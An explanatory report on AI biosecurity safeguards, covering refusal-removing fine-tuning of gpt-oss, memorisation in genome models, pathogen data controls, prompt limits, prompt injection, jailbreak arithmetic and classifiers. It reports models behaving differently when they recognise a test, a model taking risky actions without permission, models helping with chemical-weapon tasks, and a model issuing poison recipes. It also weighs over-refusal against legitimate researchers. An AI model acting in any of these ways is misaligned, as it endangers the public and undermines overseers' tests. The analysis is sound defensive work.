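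Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and, for biology, with a helpful-only version of o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored zero on long questions about the stages of a biological attack because it refused them all. The fine-tuned version did better on these than experts, who scored about 20 per cent, but worse than experts at finding faults in protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests it beat o3 only once, by one point. On four tests from SecureBio it scored about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

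The hacking version hardly improved. The original model hadn't refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version had reached High capability, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way. They could probably have scored higher, so the test exaggerates any lead that gpt-oss had over them. That error is on the side of caution for a company deciding whether a release would add to the danger. But the result is less reassuring because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried giving the model back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Wallace and colleagues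 also warn against comparing each release only with existing models, because a series of slightly better models could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a big step.

### Was it worth building?

The case for OpenAI's experiment is strong because the company cannot take back weights once it releases them. An attacker could do the same fine-tuning a week after the release, when it would be too late for OpenAI to withhold the model. The case is weaker for a model whose weights stay private. Its developer can add safeguards later, and testing the helpful-only version may be enough.

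The experiment also left OpenAI with a more dangerous version of a model that it was about to give away. OpenAI published only an outline of the method, which Wallace and colleagues thought would help attackers less than openness would help everyone else. Someone who stole the fine-tuned weights would avoid the expense of training and benefit from private data.

Those weights turned out not to be much more capable than other models of the time, but OpenAI couldn't have known that beforehand. If the biology version had reached High capability, the test would have been most useful, but the company would also have had a model that could help novices make a weapon. This risk will matter more for later releases, because Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued.

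Little is public about what happened to the fine-tuned models afterwards. Wallace and colleagues say OpenAI is not releasing the weights, and OpenAI describes the models as internal. Neither statement covers who could use the models, where the company kept them or when it would delete them.

### What a model keeps after the files have gone

Even if OpenAI had deleted the biology data as soon as training finished, the fine-tuned model would have worked just as well, because a trained model doesn't need its training data to run.

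A model sometimes memorises a passage from its training text and can reproduce it almost exactly. More often, it learns a pattern from many passages and can apply it to something new. For example, a model may be able to recite a cake recipe that appeared thousands of times in its training text, and it can write a new recipe after training on thousands of different ones.

Memorisation matters most when the exact text is the secret, such as an unpublished genetic sequence or a name in an intelligence file. Memorisation was one reason to worry about training a shared model on the Pentagon's classified documents. Researchers got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* that later work linked this kind of extraction to model size, how often the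 passage was repeated in training and how much of the surrounding text the prompt supplied.

Mao and colleagues looked for memorisation in Evo 2, a model that continues DNA sequences roughly as a chatbot continues text. They gave it short pieces of DNA from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids, small loops of DNA found mainly in bacteria. In 304 runs, they found 888 groups of closely matching continuations. In 85 of these groups (9.57 per cent), the model produced at least 500 letters that almost exactly matched a training sequence.

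That figure overstates how much the model had memorised. Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so a model can match one organism's sequence because it learned from that organism's relatives. After Mao and colleagues removed repetitive and ambiguous matches, 22 cases remained. Removing cases with near-identical relatives in the data left 11, or 4 under a stricter limit. A standard run aimed for 9,000 continuations, so clear cases were rare, but the longest matches before the final screening ran to 5,000 letters, the full length of a continuation. Evo 2's training data is public, so the matches revealed no secrets, but a model trained on private sequences could leak some of them in the same way.

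Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, show how different the two kinds of learning can look in one model. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans, then measured its perplexity on those genomes and on 12 others it had not been trained on. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4.

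Before fine-tuning, the model's median perplexity was 3.84 on the 110 training genomes and 3.83 on the other 12, hardly better than guessing. Fine-tuning lowered it to 2.16 on the training genomes but only to 3.55 on the unseen ones. Measured by loss, the improvement was seven or eight times as large on the training genomes. Most of the gain was therefore specific to those genomes, although a low perplexity doesn't prove that the model could reproduce them. Even the small improvement on unseen genomes is uncertain, because a version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73 on the same 12, and the difference from 3.55 was not statistically significant.

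Deleting the source file does not remove memorised passages or general skills from a model already trained on it. It does stop people from reading the file and other models from being trained on it, so deletion is most effective before any training. After training, the company has to treat the weights as another copy of the data, one that may be more useful than the original.

### Grading pathogen data

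Some biosecurity researchers want to control hazardous data before anyone trains a model on it. Nobody can recall high-risk biological data once it is on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out. More than 100 researchers backed a call for controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) then proposed a framework in the journal Science, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. The 100 appear to have signed only the more general call, although Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework itself.

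A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model might learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; most biological data | Open to everyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs and limits on downloading |
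| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with a verified identity and a hardware key |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or treatment | Approval for a specific use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes altered viruses with pandemic potential worse than natural ones | Screening in advance, in a secure research environment |

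In a secure research environment, scientists bring their programs to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. England's OpenSAFELY service already lets researchers study health records this way. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues add a rule that health research rarely needs: scientists who train a model inside the environment should not be able to take its weights out, because the weights could contain much of the information the controls are meant to protect.

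The proposal covers only newly created data, because existing sequences have already spread too widely. It would apply to private companies as well as scientists with government grants. An independent board would write the rules. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, when sharing data quickly can save lives. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how this exemption might have worked at the start of the pandemic. It would probably have helped once the outbreak was obvious, but the first days would have been difficult, because scientists needed to share data to find out whether the outbreak was significant.

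Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels also rest on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to an ability to gain it. The proposal puts the tightest controls on experimental results that link a virus's genes to its behaviour. If models can learn the same things from large numbers of ordinary sequences, which get lighter protection, the levels would need revision.

### Did leaving viruses out of genome models work?

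Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across all forms of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to avoid giving everyone a tool for designing human viruses. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the omission made Evo 2 worse at predicting both the sequences of human viruses and how those viruses behave.

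Since Evo 2's weights are public, anyone with the sequences missing from its training data can train it on them. After Black and colleagues did so, the model became slightly better at identifying which mutations would help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, although it had not been trained on that virus. It scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A specialised tool scored 0.8, so it would have been more useful to someone with this aim.

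Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the protection depended on how closely the new data matched the target. After 0.72 hours of fine-tuning on close relatives of a virus, using one H100 (a common AI chip), Evo 2 predicted the unseen virus about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Much longer training on more distant relatives from the same family brought a partial improvement in one case and no significant improvement in another.

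Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 ranked the effects of mutations in human viruses, using a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. After 28.9 chip-hours of fine-tuning, its score rose from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak but close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. They also found useful signals about viruses in Evo 2's internal calculations before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the model had learned something about viruses even though their sequences were left out of its training data.

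None of these tests could compare Evo 2 with a version trained on unfiltered data, because no such version exists. In October 2026, researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere avoided this problem by training their own models in matched versions, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*).

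Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting them but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. As the models got bigger, the filtered ones gained only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viruses, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. However, most of the loss came from a single family, the retroviruses, and the filter reduced performance much less on some other viruses.

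Excluding the proteins was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning on them restored the average performance of even the largest model for $47 to $79 of computing. The cost rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models, but biological models are usually small. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable for viral proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

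This supports the proposal to control new data. Leaving sequences out of a model's training data achieves little if an attacker can download them, but it could achieve much more if the attacker can't. In the mid-sized model, a narrower filter reduced performance mostly on the virus families it removed, which suggests that a model can't easily make up for missing data by learning from other families. A regulator could therefore restrict data on a few dangerous families without spoiling models for everyone else. However, Maiwald and colleagues trained each version only once, and they measured how well the models predicted viral proteins, not whether anyone could use the models to make a weapon.

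### Rules for handling the by-products

The simplest rule is to make less hazardous material. Anthropic's team did this in part by reusing published proxy questions. Their results also support trying the less hazardous kinds of classifier first and training a canary only if those fail. If a company needs a canary, it could put the documents in an existing model's prompt, which would create no new hazardous weights.

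Researchers also limit what they share. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, filtered data and fine-tuning code. Black and colleagues left out some details of their methods and offered their code only on request. These limits reduce the risk from publication, but they don't prevent someone from stealing the withheld material.

Keeping the work in a separate environment is mostly a recommendation. Bloomfield and colleagues propose using isolated computers that accept no incoming internet connections and tightly controlling what leaves them. Their proposal was for pathogen data, but the same arrangement would suit a canary model. It would have been awkward for OpenAI, whose biology version needed a web browser during training. Such a company could give the model a saved collection of web pages instead, but the test would be less realistic.

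Logging is documented practice for some assets. Anthropic, for example, monitors access to its model weights. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend logs for all data above the lowest level, with digital signatures that reveal tampering. They also recommend using software to detect unusual behaviour, such as a large download in the week before someone leaves their job. Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers suggest that a setting that turns off a safeguard should not also turn off its log.

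Deletion dates are only a recommendation so far. Neither Anthropic's filtering study nor OpenAI's gpt-oss study gives one. A useful date would have to cover the weights, versions saved during training, backups and any other model trained on the same data. Companies have a reason to resist deletion because they may want to compare a future model with the old one. They could keep the old model's scores and delete its weights, but to repeat the experiment they would still need the training data, which is much smaller than the weights and easier to steal.

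## Is telling a model not to use what it knows an adequate safeguard?

Even after a company deletes its canary models and training files, its public model may still contain a lot of knowledge about weapons. The easiest way to protect that knowledge is to instruct the model not to reveal it. This usually works when someone asks for the knowledge directly, but it is less reliable when the knowledge is only indirectly relevant to a question. A person who keeps trying may need the safeguard to fail only a few times.

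### Two ways of telling a model

A developer can give a model a written instruction, usually in the system prompt, which is standing text that software places before the user's question. The alternative is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests without such an instruction.

In Li and colleagues' notation, a written instruction changes only the supplied context *E*, while refusal training changes the weights *θ*. Neither adds *φ*, a separate check on whether the user is entitled to the information, so whether the knowledge stays hidden depends on what the model generates each time.

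An engineer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and use a different one for each product, but the prompt affects only deployments that include it. Refusal training is slower to change, but it remains in every copy of the weights unless someone fine-tunes it away.

Telling a model not to use what it knows can mean several things. At a minimum, a developer might want the model not to state the knowledge when someone asks for it. A stricter aim is to keep the knowledge from shaping the model's answers to other questions. The hardest aim is for the model to keep withholding the knowledge when someone rewords the request, splits it into parts or tries repeatedly. A model may do well at one of these and badly at another, so a single refusal rate is a poor guide to its safety.

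### Can a model act as if it didn't know something?

The best measurements of how well written instructions work come from research on forecasting rather than weapons. Researchers can't fairly test whether a model would have predicted the stock prices of 2015 if it has already read about them, so some tell the model to act as though its knowledge ended on an earlier date.

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works using 1,667 questions of three kinds. Some asked directly about a fact that had changed since the cutoff date, such as who is president of the United States. Others asked for the meaning of a word that had since gained a new one, such as TikTok. The rest asked about something that a later event had affected, without mentioning the event. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should predict that the Tokyo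 Olympics will take place in 2020. A model that answers 2021 has used its knowledge of the COVID-19 pandemic, even though its answer doesn't mention the pandemic.

Across three models and two versions of the instruction, the models followed the instruction on about 82.5 per cent of the direct questions and 70.0 per cent of the word meanings, but on only 19.2 per cent of the questions about indirect effects. The scoring for word meanings was lenient, because Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the instruction moved a definition even slightly closer to the old meaning.

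Models trained to reason before they answer did much better on the indirect questions. OpenAI's o3 complied on 48 to 53 per cent of them and DeepSeek-R1 on 70 to 72 per cent, compared with 14 to 20 per cent for GPT-4o. The weakness can therefore be reduced, but DeepSeek-R1 still failed more than a quarter of the time.

Better instructions also help. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the cutoff in a short sentence before answering, and then recall a relevant fact from before that date. On the indirect questions, GPT-4o's score on the strictest measure, which counted only answers that were right for the earlier date, rose from 50.5 to 66.4 per cent. Even with the best prompt for each model, the three models tested still failed on 29 to 41 per cent of these questions.

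Asai and colleagues also found that telling a model to think step by step could worsen its performance. GPT-4o's score on the indirect questions fell from 50.5 to 25.1 per cent. They suspect that the model wrote down later events as it reasoned and then relied on them. This doesn't contradict the better results for reasoning models, since training a model to reason is different from asking an ordinary one to write out its steps. But it suggests that more reasoning doesn't always make a model better at ignoring what it knows.

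Prompting also failed on some direct questions. Asai and colleagues collected 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 could date correctly. They told the model that its knowledge ended in or before the year of each event, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model gave the required "no" only 72 per cent of the time with a plain instruction and 89.5 per cent with the best prompt.

The percentages depend heavily on the test. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14 per cent of the indirect questions in the first study and on 57 per cent in the second. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff, which may explain part of the gap. The models may not have been trained to obey a pretended cutoff, which Gao and colleagues suggest is one reason for the failures. Developers do train models to withhold weapons information,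 so they may get better compliance. However, both studies asked about harmless facts, and nobody was trying to trick the models.

### A confidential file in the prompt

Suppose a company gives an internal assistant a confidential threat model that ranks weapons scenarios by how much they worry the safety team. The assistant can use the file to help staff plan tests, but its system prompt tells it never to reveal the ranking. An employee who isn't allowed to open the file asks for the top scenario, and the assistant declines. The employee then asks it to divide a testing budget among twenty ordinary research topics. If the assistant draws on the file, the topics closest to the top scenarios will probably get the most money. The employee then learns roughly what the company wanted to hide, even though the assistant never stated the ranking.

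The cutoff studies suggest that this kind of leak is likely, but they tested knowledge in the weights. A file in the prompt might be easier to protect, because the model can identify where it begins and ends, or harder, because the exact wording is there to copy. Either way, a better model wouldn't remove the basic difficulty. The company has a reason to supply the file only if it affects the assistant's answers, and then someone who asks enough questions can work back from those answers to the file, especially by comparing them with answers from an assistant that doesn't have it.

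Refusals can also leak information. If an assistant discusses sixteen of twenty topics and declines the other four, a user can infer that those four are the ones to look into. This is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard.

Security specialists advise against building a system like this. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* in its list of the main risks in applications built on language models. The entry advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep sensitive data out of it altogether. Even if nobody extracts the exact wording, an attacker can work out many of the rules by sending requests and watching the results.

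OWASP says that training a model not to reveal its system prompt can be effective but doesn't guarantee that the prompt stays secret. It wants permissions enforced by ordinary software that gives the same result every time and leaves a record an auditor can check, which language models don't currently do. If a company's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends running several agents, each with only the permissions its task requires.

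David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why a prompt is a poor safeguard. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in its design separates the developer's instructions from the material it is meant to work on. An attacker can therefore give the model instructions through that material, a technique called prompt injection. For instance, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve it.

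The curious employee in the example might therefore not be the only danger. Someone who could add a document to a folder that the assistant reads might get it to put the ranking in a summary for a colleague. David C doubts that developers will ever fully prevent such attacks. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, can be reliably prevented because a database can keep commands and data apart. With a language model, developers can train it to prioritize their instructions or mark untrusted text, but these methods only make an attack less likely to succeed.

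He recommends limiting what the whole system can do, so that a confused model causes little harm. He cites a simple rule from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. The assistant would then lose access to the threat model whenever it worked for an employee who couldn't open the file. He suggests that a language model may not suit the job if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

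A company can easily follow this advice for a file by leaving it out or giving the assistant a less sensitive extract, much as the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators instead of the secrets behind them. But it can't leave out virology that a model has already learned in training.

Written instructions are still useful as an extra precaution. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than when outside software called the model without a system prompt. This was true of single questions and longer conversations. A company that sells access to other developers can't assume that they will include such instructions, so it needs to build safeguards into the model itself.

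### What refusal training asks for

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that the company trains its models to refuse requests that are explicitly harmful or would enable bioweapons. On dual-use subjects, such as virology experiments and genetic engineering, the models should offer general insights that an expert could use, but leave out the step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory problems that a novice would need.

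This policy lets the model's knowledge shape its answers and limits only their detail, on the assumption that general advice is of little use to a beginner. That is a sensible way to keep the model useful to scientists, but it protects less against an experienced group. SecureBio had this concern about GPT-5.5's partial answers.

Companies report very high refusal rates for plain requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's published tests, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 passed 99.78 per cent of the tests with harmful requests. The commentary calls the test saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to show much further improvement. xAI, the developer of Grok, claimed that even without filters its models answered none of the harmful requests in its tests by default and 1 per cent under a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman (2025), in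 *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, considers xAI's claims dubious because the model didn't refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent, though he allows that xAI might have meant its safeguards to be narrow.

That disagreement shows how much a refusal rate depends on which requests the company counts as harmful. A model can refuse every request on the company's list and still answer questions that an outside expert would have included.

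### Refusing in conversation and helping in a spreadsheet

Anthropic found a different kind of gap when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 using ordinary programs through their windows, menus and buttons, instead of only exchanging messages with a user. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported in February that both Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, were more open to misuse in this setting. In some cases they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons.

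The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's finding that some of this misuse was absent or much rarer when the models only exchanged text, so the models had learned to refuse in at least some settings. Anthropic inferred that its standard training was probably less effective when a model operates a computer. A likely explanation is that refusal training teaches by example and most of the examples were conversations. A request that arrives in the middle of a task, as a cell to fill in or a file to finish, may not resemble those examples closely enough for the model to refuse.

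Anthropic described the help as small, and the tests, which were new and exploratory, don't show that Opus 4.6 could have taken anyone much closer to a weapon. It is more worrying that Anthropic had already released Opus 4.5 with the same weakness, and apparently didn't know about it until someone wrote tests for that setting. A refusal rate applies only to the settings in which the company has measured it, and developers keep creating new settings by giving models new tools.

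In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 was sometimes too eager to finish a job and took risky actions without permission. Written instructions did not reliably prevent this. They reduced some of the behavior when the model was writing code, but not when it was operating a computer through its windows and menus. This problem is separate from help with weapons, but it suggests that a written instruction, like refusal training, may work in one setting and fail in another.

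Models can also behave better because they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6's reasoning about whether it was being tested moderately affected its behaviour, mainly its willingness to go along with misuse. In another experiment, the company suppressed the model's internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts rose modestly. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi takes this as some evidence that the model may help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. The size of the effect is uncertain because suppressing those patterns might have disturbed the model in other ways. Anthropic thought that recognition of tests was not hiding any important problem, partly because it had also studied the model in real use.

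Later models have improved unevenly, with the clearest gains on plain requests, which models already handled well. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly easier to lead astray with a harmful system prompt. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 gave harmless responses to a high proportion of single harmful requests and seldom refused innocent ones. In longer conversations, Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, and some of its answers were longer and more detailed than the company wanted.

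### What did ChatGPT tell its users?

Tests can't show how people behave when they want an answer. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported on real requests, drawing partly on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relates that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and bioweapons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Some gave instructions that a high-school student could follow.

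Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* reports that OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests. The company had labelled GPT-5 potentially high-risk during internal tests because people without advanced training could use it to get answers about biological hazards. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, and that OpenAI still lowered the model's risk rating that autumn.

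OpenAI closed the users' accounts but did not report the users to the authorities, which the law did not require. It told the Journal that it reports people who seem to pose a credible real-world danger. Closing an account may stop further questions, but the user still has the answers the model already gave.

This is strong evidence that some dangerous answers reached the public, but weak evidence of how often. Nobody has published how many requests ChatGPT refused and how many it answered, so there is no rate to compare with the companies' tests. Outsiders also can't separate the bioweapons questions from the more numerous ones about poisons, which would usually threaten far fewer people. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, so earlier models may have written some of the summer's answers.

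OpenAI had announced in June 2025 that, besides training its models to refuse, it ran automatic monitors meant to block risky biological answers. If those monitors were running, a dangerous answer that reached a user had got past both the refusal training and the monitors. The case therefore shows that the system as a whole failed, but not how much each part contributed.

Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. That may be true if we compare only the facts in a book with those in a single chatbot answer, but a chatbot, unlike a book, can explain a step again in simpler words.

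### One leak and thirty answers

Some simple arithmetic shows how a high refusal rate can be reassuring in one case and not in another. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer on a share *p* of attempts, and each attempt is independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The chance of at least one leak in *n* attempts is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

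1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a leak rate of 1 per cent and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance and 299 for a 95 per cent chance. If the leak rate were 0.22 per cent, the share of harmful-request tests that Opus 4.5 didn't pass, the chance would be about 20 per cent with 100 attempts and about 89 per cent with 1,000.

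These numbers matter most when one answer is enough to do harm. They also apply when the questions come from many people. If 1,000 people each ask one dangerous question and the model answers 1 per cent of them, about ten will get an answer.

A weapons project usually requires many answers, which helps the defender. If an attacker needs 30 separate answers and has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. So a safeguard that blocks only one request in ten could stop about 96 per cent of such projects, as long as every answer is necessary and the attacker can't find the missing ones elsewhere.

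The protection disappears quickly if the attacker can repeat questions. With two independent attempts at each question, the chance of getting a given answer rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of getting all 30 rises to about 74 per cent, or about 97 per cent with three attempts. Refusals make this easier because the attacker can see which questions to ask again, whereas a wrong answer that looks right is harder to spot.

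The 4 per cent figure also depends on each answer succeeding or failing independently. With a universal jailbreak they don't, because one technique unlocks most of the questions in a field. If nine out of ten attackers have a jailbreak that works on every question and the tenth has nothing that works, each answer is still available 90 per cent of the time on average, but the chance of getting all 30 answers is 90 per cent instead of 4.

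Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. If an attacker sends the same request 100 times, the model may refuse it 100 times for the same reason, and the chance of a leak stays close to 1 per cent. Attackers therefore vary their requests. If each of 100 different techniques has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a universal jailbreak, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, which would give them most or all of the 30 answers. The first leak matters much more when it reveals a method than when it reveals a single fact. This is why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, and why an average refusal rate can look excellent until someone finds one.

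Small tests can't rule out leak rates that matter at this scale. *RefusalBench*, a public comparison of models by appliedscientific, uses 75 prompts that a model should refuse. A model that refused all 75 could still have a true leak rate of up to 3.9 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, even if the prompts were a fair sample of what attackers ask. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester would need about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

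### What refusal does well

Refusal training still has value. The model declines as part of writing its reply, so refusing doesn't require the company to run a second model on every message. The training also stops people who ask once, out of curiosity or anger, and then give up. They probably far outnumber the people prepared to spend weeks on the problem.

Refusal training also keeps working when a company makes a mistake with another safeguard. During the eleven months that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its human-feedback platforms, whatever refusal training the models had was still in place. An engineer can turn off a classifier with one setting, but removing refusal training requires altering or replacing the model.

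A model that refuses can also respond to context. In the same conversation, it can explain how a vaccine works, discuss the history of biological weapons and decline to give a production method. Because the model still has the knowledge, the company can make it available to scientists who work on treatments and detection. In 2025, OpenAI planned to give vetted institutions access to more helpful models for this purpose. If a company removes the knowledge from the weights, it has to train the model further before it can offer such access.

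But a model can't check the context a user provides. An impostor can describe the same laboratory and give the same reasons as a virologist. The commentary on Opus 4.5 describes a somewhat higher rate of mistaken refusals as acceptable, in part because users have usually been able to talk Claude out of them. That helps plausible liars as much as it helps honest researchers.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

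Developers could make models refuse more, but this would block more honest work. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of the innocent requests in Anthropic's tests, up from 0.13 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. The mistakes were mostly in a few sensitive subjects, including chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Even at these low rates, wrong refusals can outnumber correct ones, because nearly everyone who asks about such subjects has a good reason. Suppose 100 of 100,000 questions on sensitive subjects are harmful. At the rates for Opus 4.5, the model would correctly refuse almost all of those 100 and wrongly refuse about 230 innocent ones.

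A researcher who works on dangerous pathogens would meet far more refusals than this, because their ordinary questions look like the ones the company is trying to stop. SecureBio had the same problem when it tested Claude Opus 4. Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these refusals. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Neither company is being unreasonable. Refusals delay known researchers now, but nobody can measure the risk that a leak might later help an unknown attacker well enough to say exactly how often a model should refuse.

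RefusalBench combines the two kinds of error in one score, known to statisticians as Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of safe prompts refused

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, because it treats dangerous and safe prompts the same way. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 both score 0.01, so they refused dangerous prompts hardly more often than safe ones. The score is useful because a company can't improve it just by making its model refuse more often. But it gives equal weight to refusing a safe prompt and answering a dangerous one, and few people would consider a delayed experiment as bad as help with a weapon.

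Developers can reduce both errors at once if the model gets better at telling malicious requests from innocent ones, and Opus 5 seems to have done so on single questions. It is also common for a model to improve on only one of the two. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more innocent ones. Training on the words of a request cannot help a model distinguish between two people who send identical words for different reasons.

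### When is it enough?

Refusal is adequate on its own when a single leaked answer would do little damage. This covers most of what a chatbot declines, including information found in any library and questions the model can't answer well enough to help. It may also cover a model with little dangerous ability, if the company has tested it with refusals removed. A written instruction not to use certain information is enough when the people who see the model's output already have access to that information. For example, a company might reasonably tell an assistant to leave a confidential project out of meeting notes if everyone who reads the notes already knows about the project.

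Telling a model not to use what it knows is not an adequate safeguard if the model could give a novice serious help with a biological or chemical weapon. The harm could be enormous, attackers can try as often as they like, and one good jailbreak may get the model to answer most questions on the subject. By August 2025 four developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, had acknowledged that their most powerful models might give such help. Stein-Perlman notes that the companies then based their case for safety on classifiers or other filters that block harmful answers, though he found xAI's and Google DeepMind's accounts too vague to judge. OpenAI likewise described refusal as one precaution among several.

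Refusal is even weaker when the user controls the weights. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Inside a company, refusal doesn't protect against people who use helpful-only models, because those models don't refuse.

A confidential threat model in a prompt is the easiest case because, instead of telling the assistant not to use the file, the company can with almost no effort keep it away from any assistant that serves people who aren't allowed to read it. The choices are harder when the knowledge is in the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company released its newest model in two forms in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has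 a different level of safeguards. Anthropic would have had much less reason to release two versions if refusal training could make a model reliably distinguish a virologist from an impostor.

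## What do checks outside the model add?

Refusal depends on how the model interprets the request, so anyone who misleads the model defeats the safeguard. A developer can add separate programs that check the same conversation, and staff who review what an account has done over several weeks, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. These checks stop many answers that refusal training lets through, but they still rely mainly on what people type, and for some requests in biology a company also needs to know who is asking.

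### Following one request

When someone asks Claude for help with a dangerous toxin, an input classifier scores how likely the message is to be part of prohibited work before the model answers. If the score passes a threshold, the software can block the message or send it to a different model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the second option, in which requests to Claude Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Claude Opus 5 instead.

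If the message gets through, the model may still refuse. If it answers, an output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off mid-sentence, though the user may already have read the beginning.

If the company has kept a copy of the conversation, it can run slower monitors on it later. Anthropic notes that these can do better than real-time classifiers, because no user is waiting and they can use more computing power. Staff can then read a flagged conversation alongside others from the same account. If they find misuse, they can ban the account, look for linked ones and warn other companies or the authorities.

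### How written rules become a classifier

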